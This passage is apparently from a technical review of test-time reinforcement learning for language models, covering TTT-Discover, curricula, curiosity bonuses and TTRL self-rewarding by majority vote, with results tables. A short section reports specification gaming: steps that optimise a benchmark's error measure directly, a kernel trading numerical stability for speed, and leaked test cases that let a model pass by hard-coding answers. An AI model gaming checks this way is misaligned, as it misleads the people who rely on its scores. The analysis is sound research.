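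Q(s) + c · (R_max − R_min) · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and starts from those with the highest scores. Q(s) is the best reward that has come from building on s, or the reward of s itself if the system has not built on it yet. The rest of the formula is a bonus for solutions that have had little attention:

- P(s) depends on the rank of s in the archive and is larger for better solutions.
- n(s) is the number of times the system has built on s or any of its descendants, and T is the total number of times it has built on anything.
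- R_max − R_min is the range of rewards in the archive, which puts the bonus on the same scale as Q(s). The constant c was 1.

After 99 selections, for instance, √(1 + T) equals 10. A solution the system has never built on then gets ten times the bonus of a similarly ranked one it has built on nine times.

The rule adapts PUCT, which the game-playing program AlphaZero uses to decide which moves to examine. AlphaZero uses a move's average result for Q because an opponent will exploit the move's weaknesses, but only the best result matters in a search for a record. TTT-Discover also avoids picking a solution and its descendant at the same step, so that the eight starting points are not all variations of one idea.

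### What each part contributed

Both changes address plausible weaknesses. To test how much each one matters, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran eight versions on TriMul, a contest to write the fastest kernel for an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Each version made 25,600 attempts. The runtimes are those of each run's best kernel on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Training | Starting point of each attempt | Best runtime (µs) |
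|---|---|---|
| None (best-of-N) | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward (naive method) | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| None | Earlier solution, PUCT | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Earlier solution, PUCT | 1,986 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | Earlier solution, PUCT | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Earlier solution, simpler rule | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β (full method) | Earlier solution, PUCT | 1,203 |

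State reuse made by far the largest difference, reducing the frozen model's best runtime by 61%. Training from scratch reduced the best runtime by only 0.4% with the average-reward objective and 1.5% with the entropic objective. The naive method therefore gave practically the same result as best-of-N.

The training objective became important once states were reused. Average-reward training improved on the frozen model by less than 4%, while the full method improved on it by 42%. Only the two versions that combined reuse with an adaptive β beat the best human kernel, which ran in 1,371 microseconds. The selection rule mattered less, since a simple rule that picks a solution at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the best one reached 1,329 microseconds.

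This interaction probably arises because the two changes help each other. The entropic objective gives an unusually good kernel a large influence on training, and reuse makes that kernel the starting point for later attempts. Without reuse, the model has to reproduce the whole kernel from memory, so a slightly higher probability of writing it helps little.

These results cover only one problem, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The results from scratch are all within 1.5% of each other, so their order is not good evidence that one method is better than another. Neither is the 75-microsecond difference between no training and average-reward training with reuse. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 5,352 and 2,061. The gap between 2,061 and 1,203 is also large, but early luck can have a lasting effect in a search with reuse, because every later attempt may build on a lucky find.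 Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention such a find in the run with the simpler rule. They also say that they did not tune the reduced versions separately, and that tuning might improve them.

The experiment also affects how we should interpret the paper's main comparisons, which are between TTT-Discover and best-of-N from scratch. On TriMul, most of the difference comes from reusing earlier solutions, which doesn't require changing the weights. A frozen model that can also reuse its solutions is a fairer baseline for the effect of training.

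### Results across four fields

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried. Besides the kernels, these include mathematics problems, past programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, and removing noise from biological data.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
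| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel, H100, µs (lower) | 1,371 | none given | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA kernel, µs (lower) | 1,654 | none given | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
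| Denoising, blood cells (higher) | 0.64 | none given | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The Erdős problem, which dates from 1955, involves dividing the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and counting, for each k, the pairs with one number from each set whose difference is k. The problem is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a multiple of n, when n is very large. A suitable step function proves an upper bound on the answer, and TTT-Discover found one with 600 steps whose bound improved on the human record by 0.000051. The best known lower bound is 0.379005, so the result closed just under 3% of the gap between the two bounds. Best-of-N, with no training or reuse, achieved about 40% of this improvement.

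The autocorrelation inequalities concern the convolution of a non-negative function with itself. TTT-Discover set a record on the first inequality starting from random functions, whereas the previous record came from refining an earlier AI system's construction. It did not beat the record on the second inequality. When the task was to pack 26 or 32 circles into a square, a run with the much smaller Qwen3-8B model only matched the best known results.

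The kernel results were similarly mixed. The best TriMul kernel took less than half as long as the best human one on the A100, an older graphics processor (2,198 against 4,531 microseconds), although the researchers had timed kernels only on the H100 during training. For MLA, an operation in DeepSeek's language models, the contest used an AMD processor that they could not rent in sufficient numbers. They trained on timings from an Nvidia processor instead and hoped the results would carry over. Their best kernel was not significantly faster than the top human entry on any of three AMD machines. Most of the MLA kernels relied on an automatic compiler and contained little other optimisation.

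Both AtCoder programs would have won their contests. The margin in the geometry contest was 65 points out of 567,000, and that run started from another AI system's program, which would have come fifth. The scheduling run started from scratch, and the frozen model's best attempt scored 9% less than the trained model's.

Some searches with a frozen model came much closer to TTT-Discover. OpenEvolve, an open-source program that repeatedly puts earlier solutions into a frozen model's prompt, scored 0.70 on the denoising test for blood cells, against 0.71 for TTT-Discover. On a second set of cells, the scores were 0.71 and 0.73. The human result was 0.64 on both sets, so most of the improvement over it was possible without training. OpenEvolve did worse in mathematics, but this may be partly because its prompts grew so long that many answers ran out of space.

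### Practising on easier or related problems

A proof usually passes or fails, so it does not provide the graded rewards that TTT-Discover needs. The model can instead practise on other problems that it sometimes solves.

As Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematical proofs, prompts a language model at test time to write easier versions of the test problem, then runs reinforcement learning on them. An easier version might restrict a theorem to a special case or add an assumption. Formal mathematics suits this approach because the proof checker can verify a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before.

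AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Nature* published its developers' account in 2025. This result reflects the whole system, including its training before the contest, so it can't be used to measure how much practising on variants of a problem contributed. Such practice can also be wasted if the variants are easy for a reason that does not apply to the original problem.

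In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) selected practice problems from existing collections. They assembled about 265,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, each with a way to check answers. For a given set of test questions, they used SIFT, a selection rule that balances relevance against redundancy, to pick 1,000 tasks, which they call a *test-time curriculum*. The model then practised on these tasks with GRPO, making two passes through them with 16 attempts at each task per pass.

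The main baseline was the same model trained on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the same collection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B, with 8,192 tokens allowed per answer and its long reasoning mode turned off.

| Test | Initial model | After 1,000 random tasks | After 1,000 selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
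| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| MATH500 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 20.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| CodeElo (programming) | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| Average | 31.3 | 42.2 | 46.6 |

Practice on selected tasks raised the average by 15.3 points, but practice on random tasks raised it by 10.9, so only 4.4 points show the value of fitting the practice to the test. With a newer model of 4 billion weights, random tasks did slightly better than selected ones on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The reported scores are also the highest accuracy on the test questions that the researchers recorded during each run, which inflates both trained columns. AIME has 30 questions a year, so a single question is worth 3.3 points.

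Part of any gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the right format. Hübotter and colleagues estimate how much of the gain remains without this effect. Suppose a model gives a readable answer 80% of the time and a readable, correct answer 20% of the time. If unreadable answers are no more likely to rest on correct reasoning than readable ones, the model reasons correctly at most 20/80 = 25% of the time. If training then raises its accuracy to 40%, at least 15 points must come from better reasoning. By this measure, Qwen3-8B still improved substantially on average.

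The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40% to 62% on AIME 2025 and from 28% to 43% on CodeElo. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, although they saw this mostly with many more attempts per problem. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the gains to both the selected tasks and changes to their training algorithm. The random-task baseline also used those changes.

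Most of these experiments used one curriculum for a whole benchmark. To test the method on single problems, the researchers also built 30 curricula, one for each AIME 2025 question, and the results were at least as good as with the shared one. This is evidence that the method can work when only one question is available. However, the method depends on a collection that contains useful practice, which is likely for school competitions but much less likely for open research problems.

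### Rewarding unfamiliar directions

Even when partial credit is available, training can concentrate on an early success and neglect an approach that would have led to higher rewards later. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover's reward. A second, small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change with each token the model writes. A token gets a bonus when this prediction is worse than usual, which is taken as a sign that the model is in an unfamiliar state. To avoid rewarding surprise everywhere, CURIO gives the bonus only to tokens that were not the model's most likely choice, and it reduces the bonus's weight as training goes on.

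The experiments used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 235 billion weights and up to 25,600 attempts per run. The control was the same program with the bonus switched off. All figures are averages over three runs, so they also help check how much ordinary TTT-Discover training gains over a frozen model. Some of the results are below, along with the best of four frozen searches.

| Task and model size | Best frozen search | TTT-Discover | With curiosity bonus |
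|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap, 8 billion (lower is better) | 0.381002 | 0.380995 | 0.380932 |
| Hadamard matrices, 8 billion (higher) | 0.5776 | 0.5809 | 0.6048 |
| Hadamard matrices, 14 billion (higher) | 0.5902 | 0.5864 | 0.6061 |
| Hadamard matrices, 235 billion (higher) | not tested | 0.7846 | 0.9284 |
| Denoising, mouse lung cells, 8 billion (higher) | 0.7118 | 0.6468 | 0.7165 |
| Denoising, mouse lung cells, 14 billion (higher) | 0.6966 | 0.7012 | 0.7218 |

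The bonus improved the average result on five of the six mathematical tasks at every model size and tied on the sixth, circle packing. The largest relative gain was 18.3%, on the Hadamard task with the largest model. This consistency is encouraging, but the paper does not report how much the three runs differed.

The 10.8% gain on mouse lung cells is partly due to a weak baseline, since the 8-billion-parameter control scored 0.6468, worse than three of the four frozen searches. ThetaEvolve, an earlier test-time reinforcement learning system, scored 0.7207 on the same task, higher than CURIO. Feng and colleagues also chose the weight of the bonus separately for most tasks, using the 14-billion-parameter model's results on those same tasks. On some tasks, the highest weight they tried did worse than no bonus.

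The explanation is tentative, because the small network may predict poorly even when an idea is not new. Programs written with the bonus were more varied, but the measure compares only their length, number of lines and characters. Two programs can differ in all three and still use the same method.

Without the bonus, training beat every frozen search in 11 of the 12 comparisons on mathematical tasks with the two smaller models. Most of these leads were small, far below the 42% in the kernel experiment. All the frozen searches except best-of-N reused earlier solutions, so these comparisons come closer to isolating the value of training.

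Riaz and colleagues instead train five LoRA adapters at once and measure unfamiliarity by how much their predictions disagree, giving a bonus where they do. The best reward rose on three of four mathematical problems, but by less than half a percent each time. These were single runs of only 384 attempts with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Training a small model to guide a large one

When a model writes a whole program that fails, the reward does not show whether the idea or the code was at fault. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two models. Their method, Guidance-TTT, trains a small model to suggest in ordinary language how to change an earlier solution. A much stronger frozen model, usually GLM-5.2, turns the suggestion into a complete program. The checker scores the program, and the small model learns from the score. The method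 keeps TTT-Discover's entropic objective and rule for selecting solutions, but a run makes only 3,840 attempts.

On a task of packing irregular shapes, the system scored 91.89 out of 100, compared with 89.10 for the best human program and 83.72 for TTT-Discover. It also beat earlier published results on the AtCoder scheduling contest, with 850.1 million points, and on TriMul, with a time of 1,129 microseconds. The previous best published time on TriMul was 1,131 microseconds, though a public entry was faster, at 1,128.

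These results reflect both a new training method and a stronger frozen model. A comparison on two of the tasks helps separate their effects by using an 8-billion-parameter model throughout.

| Version | Packing score (higher is better) | TriMul, µs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guide with GLM-5.2 | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen guide with GLM-5.2 | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained guide that also sees a second earlier solution | 82.12 | 1,167 |
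| Small model trained to write whole programs | 41.63 | 9,665 |

Training the guide added 7 points on the packing task and reduced the TriMul runtime by 2.5%. Jiang and colleagues take the last row as evidence that training on suggestions is better than training on complete programs. But that version also lacks GLM-5.2, and an 8-billion-weight model would probably write worse programs however it was trained. The search can also be sensitive to what the guide is shown. In the third row, showing it a second solution changed both results by more than the training did, and in opposite directions.

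The choice of frozen model mattered at least as much. With gpt-oss-120b in place of GLM-5.2, the packing score fell from 91.89 to 83.19, slightly below TTT-Discover's score with the same 120-billion-weight model. The run cost about $120, compared with $283 for TTT-Discover, but it also made less than a sixth as many attempts, so training a smaller model explains only part of the saving.

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the prompts, tools and control settings that a frozen model uses in its search. On two mathematical problems, with 320 rollouts per version, this worked better than training the model that writes the solutions, though each figure comes from a single run.

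### When a better score misses the goal

Even a perfectly reliable checker can measure the wrong thing, but there is little risk of this in the Erdős problem because the score is the mathematical result itself. Davide Torlo, the mathematician who reviewed the constructions for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, explains that anyone can verify the new bounds by evaluating the functions at a finite set of points.

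In the denoising task, the reward is only a substitute for accuracy against the true counts. Sequencing the genetic activity of single cells misses many molecules, and a denoising program estimates the true counts. Since nobody knows these counts, the benchmark divides the observed molecules in two and tests how well the program predicts one part from the other. TTT-Discover trained on pancreas cells and did well on blood and lung cells, so it had not just memorised one dataset. But some of the steps it added to the existing program directly optimise the benchmark's measure of error. Eric Sun, the biologist who reviewed the result, cautions that better scores may not lead to new biological insight and asks for tests on biologically relevant tasks.

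The organisers of the kernel contest similarly warn that the winning TriMul kernel could cause numerical instability in a full application because it stores intermediate values with 16 bits each. Doing so saves time and stays within the contest's tolerance for error. Rankings by speed also depend on the software used for the measurement. The kernel that took 1,161 microseconds on the official leaderboard took 1,262 when Jiang and colleagues timed it with their own setup. That difference is far larger than the 2 microseconds by which their kernel beat the previous best published result.

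Jiang and colleagues also tested their programs for the Lasso, a statistical method, on data outside the benchmark. The two programs that GLM-5.2 wrote solved all 15 new cases to the required accuracy. A program that gpt-oss-120b wrote in the same kind of search failed on two of the four cases that used real datasets.

Sometimes the evaluation setup reveals the answers to the model. Hübotter and colleagues found that the standard evaluation software for two programming benchmarks put some, and often all, of the private test cases into the prompt as examples, so a model could pass by writing a separate rule for each case. They removed the examples before running their experiments. Ma and colleagues hide the scoring program from the models, block network access and check every tool the trained model writes, but they describe these measures as part of their protocol, not as an independently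 verified guarantee.

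## Experiments with rewards the model gives itself

Most questions have no automatic checker. A program can time a piece of code, but it can't mark an answer to a new exam problem without the correct answer, and no program could mark the answers to many medical or legal questions. To learn from its attempts at such questions, a model has to supply its own reward, based on either how much its attempts agree or how confident it is in each one. This depends on the model being more consistent, or more confident, when it is right.

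### How TTRL works

*TTRL* uses the model's most frequent answer to each question as the label and rewards attempts that match it. The model samples 64 attempts per question for the vote, and GRPO then updates the weights using 32 of them. On AIME 2024, training makes 80 passes through the 30 questions, so the model samples 5,120 attempts at each. Training makes 30 passes through AMC, an easier contest, and 10 through the 500 problems of MATH-500.

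The model is then scored on new answers to the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training, averaged over 16 sampled answers per question. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion weights | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
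| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These gains are large for a method that uses no correct answers. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as it did when trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

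But each run trains on a whole unlabelled test set, so these results do not show how well TTRL would work on a single new question.

Answers from a frozen model can also be put to a vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that a vote among 16 answers from the 1.5-billion-weight model, without TTRL training, is correct on 19.2% of AIME questions, 49.4% of AMC questions and 65.0% of MATH-500 questions. A single answer from the TTRL-trained model is correct on 15.8%, 48.9% and 73.0%, respectively. In this comparison, training does better than voting only on MATH-500, although the trained model then needs much less compute per question.

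*TTRL* reports a more favourable comparison, with the trained model's average on AMC more than 20 points above the untrained model's vote. Since the final average is 48.9%, the untrained vote would be below 29%, far from the 49.4% in the other paper. The two papers must have used different settings, so the size of TTRL's advantage over voting is uncertain.

### Wrong labels and "lucky hits"

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight model's initial vote gave the right answer to only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those the correct label would have given. If the label is wrong, an attempt with a different wrong answer still gets 0, as it should. *TTRL* calls this a "lucky hit" and uses it to explain why training works despite bad labels. The model's mistakes on hard questions were widely scattered, with the most frequent answer making up only 16.6% of attempts, so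 most of them correctly got 0.

This explanation is weaker than the 92% suggests. Suppose that two of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other seven all give different wrong answers. The vote rewards the two matching attempts, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. The mean reward is 0.2, which gives those two attempts an advantage of +0.8 each and the other eight, including the right one, −0.2 each. The update therefore makes a wrong answer more likely. Giving every attempt a reward of 0 would be correct for nine of the ten but would teach the model nothing. If training on such a question helps, it must do so by improving the model's answers to other questions.

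*TTRL* also describes when the method fails. Some runs on AIME never settled because of a poor choice of sampling temperature (which controls how random the attempts are) or batch size. The more basic problem is that the model may know too little about the task. The 1.5-billion-weight model, trained separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, gained 45 points on the easiest level but only 17 on the hardest.

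### Why voting drives answers apart

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, a vote of five attempts is right when at least three of them are. The chance of this is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the chance is 0.32. On average, training therefore makes the right answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, and each change makes the next vote more lopsided.

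Suppose each update doubles the odds of the answer that wins the vote, and the more likely answer always wins. Over three updates, a model that starts with a 60% chance of answering correctly rises to 75%, 86% and then 92%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 25%, 14% and then 8%.

With only five answers per vote, luck also matters. The model that starts at 60% has a 32% chance of losing the first vote. If it does, the update halves its odds and leaves it at 43%, so the next vote will probably be wrong too. A few unlucky votes early on can therefore train the model to give the wrong answer to a question it usually got right.

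Wang and colleagues separate these two sources of error. One is bias in the model itself, when its most likely answer is wrong. The other is sampling variation, when the vote happens to miss the most likely answer. If the model is right with probability ρ and m attempts vote, the chance of the second error is at most

e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

This falls quickly as m grows, but the bias does not change. With 65 votes instead of five, the majority answer is correct about 95% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 5% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. More votes make the label less likely to be correct when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

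Without outside information, a confident wrong majority is indistinguishable from a confident right one. Wang and colleagues therefore address only the sampling variation. Their method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It would not help with a question on which 90% of attempts make the same mistake.

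Real questions usually have many possible answers, so the right one can win the vote with much less than half of the attempts, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. Scattered mistakes do much less harm to the vote than systematic ones, such as a misreading that most attempts share.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, study the long-run effect of such rewards. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their main theorem concerns a majority-vote reward on one question. If the same answer wins every vote and every update makes it more likely, the model converges to always giving that answer. The relative probabilities of the different ways of reaching it stay the same.

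The argument uses the ideal policy for a reward with a KL penalty. This policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, so repeated steps bring that answer's probability arbitrarily close to 1. Actual training takes only part of each ideal step, and the theorem's second assumption is then too weak to guarantee full convergence, since a probability can rise at every step and still level off at, say, 0.8. The majority answer still becomes more likely, and the paper extends the argument to rewards for confidence, so all of these rewards sharpen the preferences the model already has.

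To see this on single problems, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to facing a single new question without a checker. After 100 passes, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

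*TTRL* reports that a model's average accuracy rises above the accuracy of its initial majority vote, and that the vote itself improves during training. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately could never raise the average above the initial vote, so what the model learns from some questions must change its answers to others.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-weight model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, basing rewards on majority votes in one run and correct labels in the other. At first the majority-vote run matched or slightly beat the other on three contest benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell, while the model's attempts at each problem continued to agree more with one another. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline.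 Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

They compared five rewards, which failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most other attempts | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
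| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Very short answers |

The last two failures follow from how the rewards are calculated. The product of token probabilities shrinks with every token, so an answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each scores 0.35, while one of 200 tokens at 0.99 each scores only 0.13. A short, careless answer can therefore beat a long, careful one. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty on length but rewards padding. If 100 tokens of reasoning have a probability of 0.8 each, their average log-probability is about −0.22. Adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.999 each raises the average to −0.02 without improving the reasoning. Voting uses only the final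 answer, so shortening or padding the reasoning doesn't directly raise the reward.

Some models collapse much sooner than others. In one set of runs with majority votes, a Llama model with 8 billion weights failed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model with further training remained stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct labels. He and colleagues propose using the number of steps before collapse to choose a model for such training, because measuring it takes little compute. They say this requires no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, which can only be measured with correct answers.

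### Why small test sets are safer

He et al. varied the training set from 32 to 16,384 problems, always training for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Training on the 40 questions of a 2023 AMC set was also stable and improved the model's results on those questions and on AIME 2024.

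Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems with small, local changes, while thousands of problems push all its behaviour in one direction. The model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice as high with 512. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, since the divergence could be higher for other reasons.

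A harsher test used 32 problems on which the model's vote was wrong and more than 40% of its attempts gave the same wrong answer. After 100 steps, every vote was still wrong, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose.

He and colleagues conclude that test-time training is a safe use of these rewards, which is true in the sense that the model did not collapse. But its answers to those 32 problems were all wrong, and it gave them with more confidence than before.

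The improvement on other questions should also be interpreted cautiously. In a related experiment, training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set. These were the same two problems the model had corrected when it trained on them alone, because its most confident attempts at them were usually right. Almost any training that made the model more decisive might therefore have corrected them.

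### How correct answers disappear during training

An average can hide opposite changes in individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each question while training three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with TTRL. They classed 44.5% of questions as solvable throughout, 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. They therefore call most of the apparent learning an illusion.

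Most of the damage occurred in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, it degraded on 53.8% of the questions and learned 0.2%, while Qwen3 4B degraded on 0.8% and learned 0.4%.

After TTRL, the Llama model must still have answered many of the "degraded" questions correctly some of the time. If it had always been wrong on the degraded 53.8% of MATH-500, its score could have been at most 46.2%, but the paper reports that its score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Gains on other questions therefore outweighed the declines.

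For questions that ended badly, Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the right answer won the vote. With the Llama model on MATH-500, it won about 58% of these votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. They call the early period, when the right answer is still competitive, the "extinction window". Part of the decline is expected because the questions were chosen for ending badly. But the high starting point means that during training the model lost right answers it had been giving quite often.

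The most useful warning sign was the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The flip rate first rose, then collapsed as the model settled on its answers, and scores fell only afterwards. The Llama model still gave the right answer in 41.1% of its attempts on MATH-500 while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after the collapse. The flip rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so a fall alone doesn't show whether the model is settling on right or wrong answers.

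Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses this signal in three ways. It reduces the reward while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers that appear in at least a quarter of the attempts, and often skips questions on which the model has settled on one answer after earlier being split. Compared with TTRL, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for a Qwen2.5 model, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3.

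However, the baseline for the Llama model looks weak. TTRL's developers reported 61.6% for the same model on MATH-500, higher than both the TTRL result (52.1%) and the TTRL-Guard result (57.3%) in this comparison. Lin and colleagues say that the window hardly opens when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong at the start, so their method offers little help with the hardest questions.

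### Repairs to the vote

Several other groups have tried to make the label or the reward more reliable, most directly by bringing in outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (T³RL) uses a language model to rewrite each attempt as a short Python program, run it and check whether the result matches the attempt's answer. An attempt that passes counts as more than one vote, and as five in the most successful setting. Suppose six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. If the programs confirm only two of the right attempts, the right answer gets 2 × 5 + 2 = 12 votes and the wrong one gets 6.

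T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by 1 to 5 points. The checks were right only about 73% of the time with the 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model, so giving confirmed attempts extra votes worked better than discarding the others. In most runs, the checker was a separate model trained for programming. When the mathematics model checked its own work, it scored 16.7% on AIME, compared with 20.8% with the separate checker and 15.8% with TTRL. Two other models kept nearly all of the gain when they checked their own work.

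The advantage was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model started at 52.1%. TTRL lowered this to 48.6%, whereas T³RL with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. T³RL works best when a question can be translated accurately into something a tool can check. If the program contains the same misinterpretation of the question as the attempt, it will confirm the wrong answer.

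Du, Huang and Li (2026) object in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a vote discards all information except the winning answer. Their method, DARE, rewards each answer according to its share of the attempts and gives more weight to answers the model wrote with less uncertainty. It also adds a bonus for rare answers with low uncertainty and drops very rare answers.

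This gives minority answers limited help. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and the model is equally sure of each, their basic rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The average reward over all attempts is 0.38, so the most common answer still has a positive advantage and the other two have negative ones. The bonus cannot reverse this order while the model is equally sure of each answer. For an answer with share p and uncertainty u, the full reward is p + α(1 − p)(1 − u), where α is at most 1, and for a fixed u between 0 and 1 this never falls as p rises. A correct minority answer can overtake the majority only if the model was more certain while writing it. DARE therefore relies less on frequency and partly on the model's confidence.

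In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) found that very common answers are mostly right and very rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between are hard to classify as right or wrong. Their method, DDRL, therefore trains only on attempts with the most common answer and those with the rarest answers.

With GRPO's usual scaling, if a share q of the attempts wins the vote, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). This is 1 when half of the attempts agree but 2.6 when only an eighth do, so winning attempts count more when the win is narrow and unreliable. DDRL instead uses fixed advantages of +1 and −1. It ends with a round of ordinary fine-tuning on attempts that match the trained model's majority answer.

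Compared with TTRL, average accuracy rose from 45.9% to 52.9% for the 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model, from 40.3% to 41.6% for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and from 35.3% to 39.8% for Llama 3.1. Leaving out the middle answers did little by itself for the two Qwen models, which averaged 46.1% and 40.0%, but it provided most of Llama's gain. For the mathematics model, nearly 6 of the 7 points came from the final fine-tuning, which simply imitates the majority answers, so that model's gain is weak evidence about whether removing doubtful attempts works.

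The same mathematics model appears in several of these papers, so we can compare the methods with each other and with a frozen model.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion weights) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, one answer | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 | |
| Frozen, vote of 16 | 19.2 | 49.4 | 65.0 | The most common answer is right |
| Frozen, tool-checked vote of 16 | 20.8 | 51.5 | 65.5 | A program can check the answer |
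| TTRL | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 | The most common answer is right |
| T³RL | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 | A program can check the answer |
| DARE | 19.8 | 50.2 | 73.6 | Common or confident answers are right |
| DDRL | 25.0 | 52.9 | 80.7 | Very common answers are right |

Most of the differences between methods in the first column amount to one or two AIME questions. On both contests, a frozen model with a tool-checked vote did as well as T³RL, and only DDRL scored higher. The trained models have a clear advantage on MATH-500. After training, they also need only one answer per question, about 1,600 tokens compared with 96,000 for the checked vote. Training therefore uses fewer tokens overall if the model will answer many similar questions, but not if it answers a test set only once, because training itself takes thousands of attempts.

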